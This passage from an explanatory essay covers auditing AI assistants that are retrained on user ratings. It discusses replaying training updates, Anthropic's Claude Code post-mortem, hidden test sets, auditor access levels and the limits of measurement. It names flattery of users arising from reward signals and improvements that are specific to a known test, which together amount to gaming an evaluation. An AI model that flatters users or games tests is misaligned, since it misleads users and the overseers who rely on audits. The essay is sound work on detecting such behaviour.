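| Warmth towards the other party, surveyed after the experiment | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Warmth towards the other party, surveyed in the feed | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
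| Anger, surveyed in the feed | −5.05 (−7.68 to −2.42) | +5.13 (2.05 to 8.22) |

Piccardi and colleagues compare the change in warmth to about three years of change in American partisan feeling. Two of the intervals only just exclude zero, so the size of the effect is quite uncertain, but opposite treatments had opposite effects, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The effects on emotion had disappeared by the final survey, so an auditor who asked about anger only then would have found no effect.

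The design has several features worth copying. The researchers fixed their analysis in advance. Surveys appeared in equivalent positions in the feeds of treated and control participants, so a difference in timing couldn't explain the results. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that they removed no posts because removal might raise concerns about censorship. About 74% of participants reported no effect on their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

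X's usual measures would probably not have revealed the change in feeling, because the experiment found no significant difference in time spent, posting or resharing. Hostile posts may still affect engagement. People shown extra hostile posts reshared 1.07% of posts, compared with 0.52% in the control group, but the study was too small to tell whether that difference was due to chance.

Piccardi and colleagues think that earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram may have found no effect on political hostility because switching people to a chronological feed didn't single out the posts most likely to polarise them. If they are right, an auditor who changes one part of a loop and sees no effect has learned little about the other parts.

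Both browser experiments measured how people respond to different content, but not what happens when a company trains its next model on those responses, so neither covered a whole loop. An auditor needs to repeat the training to measure that effect.

### Replaying past updates

A replay repeats an old update with one input changed. To replay the assistant's week 12 update, the auditor needs that week's starting model, all the ratings collected by then, the training code and its settings. The auditor first repeats the update several times without changing anything, because training involves some randomness. If these runs produce flattery rates between 9% and 11%, and a run without the thumbs ratings produces 6%, the ratings are probably part of the cause of the flattery. A result of 9.5% would not show whether the ratings had an effect, because randomness alone could produce it.

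A replay works best for a single week. The saved ratings are for the original model's answers, so if the replayed model answers differently, nobody has rated its new answers. A ten-week replay would have to use ratings of another model's answers or rely on simulated users. Auditors can still use a short replay to find a likely cause, then test that cause on a small group of real users.

An auditor can also replay an old failure to test a new safeguard. After a bug in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, passed several rounds of human and automated review, the company ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code again. With access to all the relevant code, the reviewer found the bug when it used the model Opus 4.7, but not when it used Opus 4.6. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one bug and doesn't show how often the newer reviewer would wrongly flag sound code.

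### A prompt change that passed its tests

That bug was one of three faults described in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a post-mortem from April 2026.

| Change | In effect | Why Anthropic didn't catch it sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April | Tests showed slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits, which seemed a fair exchange |
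| Deleting old reasoning when a user returned after an hour | 26 March to 10 April | A bug repeated the deletion on every turn, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce |
| An instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | The set of tests was too narrow |

The third change added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude Code gives the model. The line limited messages between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless the task needed more. Anthropic tested the change internally for several weeks and saw no decline on the evaluations it ran.

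After users complained, Anthropic ran ablations, removing one line of the prompt at a time to see what each contributed, and used a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the new line immediately. The broader evaluations probably mattered more than the ablations, because the first tests had also been meant to detect harm from the new line. Anthropic doesn't say how many evaluations it ran. If it ran dozens, one could fall by 3% by chance, although a drop in both models makes that less likely.

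None of the three changes affected the API, which other companies' software uses to access the models directly. An auditor who tested the models through the API throughout March and April would not have seen the faults, even though people using Claude Code were getting worse results.

The timing also hid the causes, because each change reached different users on a different schedule and the combined effect looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. It also says that too few of its staff were using exactly the version the public had. An auditor could separate such effects by listing every change with its dates and the users who received it, then comparing complaints from users with and without each change.

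Anthropic promised broad tests and continued ablations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. For changes that might make the product less intelligent, it also promised waiting periods and gradual releases. A gradual release provides a temporary comparison group with almost no extra work, as long as the company chooses the first users at random. Volunteers would be less useful because they may differ from other users.

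Removing components one at a time can fail to identify the cause of a fault if two of them can each produce it alone. In the earlier illustration of the GPT-4o update, the flattering answer scored higher only when both new reward signals were present, so removing either would have exposed the problem. But if each new signal added 2.5 points, either alone would outweigh the main signal's two-point penalty. An auditor who removed them one at a time would see flattery continue both times and might wrongly conclude that neither signal was responsible. Testing every combination of ten components would take 1,024 training runs, so auditors have to choose which pairs to test, perhaps starting with changes the company introduced together.

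### Tests that developers never see

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) warn about superficial fixes to a known test in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. An auditor can measure the effect of such fixes with two tests of the same behaviour, one that the developer is allowed to use and one that the auditor keeps secret.

Suppose January's release flatters users in 8% of conversations on both tests, so the tests are about equally hard. Six months later, the rate is 2% on the open test and 6% on the secret one. The rate fell by six points on the open test but only two on the secret one, so the other four points of improvement are probably specific to the open test.

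The auditor needs a new secret test once the company has retrained the model in response to the old test's results. Cen and Alur also point out that reusing data across audits undermines the usual statistical guarantees, so the auditor should write several sets of questions at the start and compare them all on January's release.

### The access each test needs

Casper and colleagues distinguish several kinds of access an auditor can have. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access includes the model's weights and internal activity, and allows the auditor to train the model further. Grey-box access lies between the two. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the company built and uses the model, such as its code, training data, deployment details and internal test results.

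| Test of the weekly assistant | Access needed |
|---|---|
| The same questions for every release | Black-box, including old releases |
| A search for behaviour that ordinary questions don't trigger | White-box, for the strongest methods |
| Checks of the objective, the ratings and the register | Outside-the-box |
| Replay, or removing part of the training | Outside-the-box, plus computing power |
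| A comparison group of users | Control over which release each person gets |
| The stopping drill | A senior manager's permission, kept from duty staff |

Most of this plan requires more than white-box access to the current release. An auditor could have every weight of model 26 and still not know how many variants the company discarded or who supplied the ratings. METR sought outside-the-box access when it asked to analyse OpenAI's internal incidents. Running a comparison group or a drill requires even more access, because the auditor also has to change how the loop runs.

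Cen and Alur argue that any useful audit needs at least black-box access. The same training data or procedure can produce models that behave quite differently, so an auditor who sees only those can't draw firm conclusions about the trained model. The model's answers are direct evidence of how it behaves. Black-box tests are also relatively cheap, reveal few trade secrets, and still work after a company changes a model's design, which makes them well suited to comparing 26 releases.

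Cen and Alur accept that such tests can't reveal a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice, so they disagree with Casper and colleagues mostly about how much more to require. They think access to the entire training process is often unnecessary, partly because auditors can't tailor an audit to every system. That is a good reason not to demand such access for every chatbot, but it is less persuasive for a claim about the effects of retraining, because questioning one release provides little evidence about the next.

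Casper and colleagues describe ways to protect companies' legitimate secrets. For example, an auditor can run any analysis on a model through a controlled connection without being able to copy its weights. Similarly, the company could run replays on its own machines while the auditor chooses what to change in each one. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) describes a related "cooperative audit", in which a platform gives an auditor special access under rules that protect the auditor's independence.

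Auditors without such access have to rely on bots or volunteers. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) notes that current audits of algorithms can be hard to reproduce and that their results may not stay valid for long. Bots help auditors find out what an algorithm shows different kinds of user, but they can't become angry or dependent, so they can't replace a comparison group of people.

### What an audit may be unable to measure

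Detecting rare harms requires very large groups. Suppose a severe crisis normally affects 1 user in 100,000 over six months and retraining doubles that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, an auditor would need about 2.4 million people in each group. A company with hundreds of millions of users could arrange that, but an outside auditor recruiting volunteers could not. Someone would also have to identify the crises, many of which would never appear in the company's records.

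Slow effects are harder to audit because a comparison group becomes less useful over time. Over five years, people on January's release would switch to other assistants or stop using assistants. The release would also become so outdated that keeping anyone on it would be unfair, and the two groups would differ in much more than the effects of retraining on ratings. If heavy use gradually makes people worse at solving problems alone, a six-month audit might find only a small early sign. Lam and colleagues note that even the adjustment they saw in a week might later level off or reverse.

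When the effects spread through a whole society, both groups may change together, for example if people on January's release work with colleagues who have become used to flattery. Introducing the weekly releases in some towns before others could help, as long as people mostly influence others in their own town.

If an assistant changed its political advice shortly before an election, an auditor could replay the update, measure how the answers changed and perhaps test how the new answers affect volunteers. These tests would not establish whether the change decided the election, because nobody can rerun the vote with the previous release.
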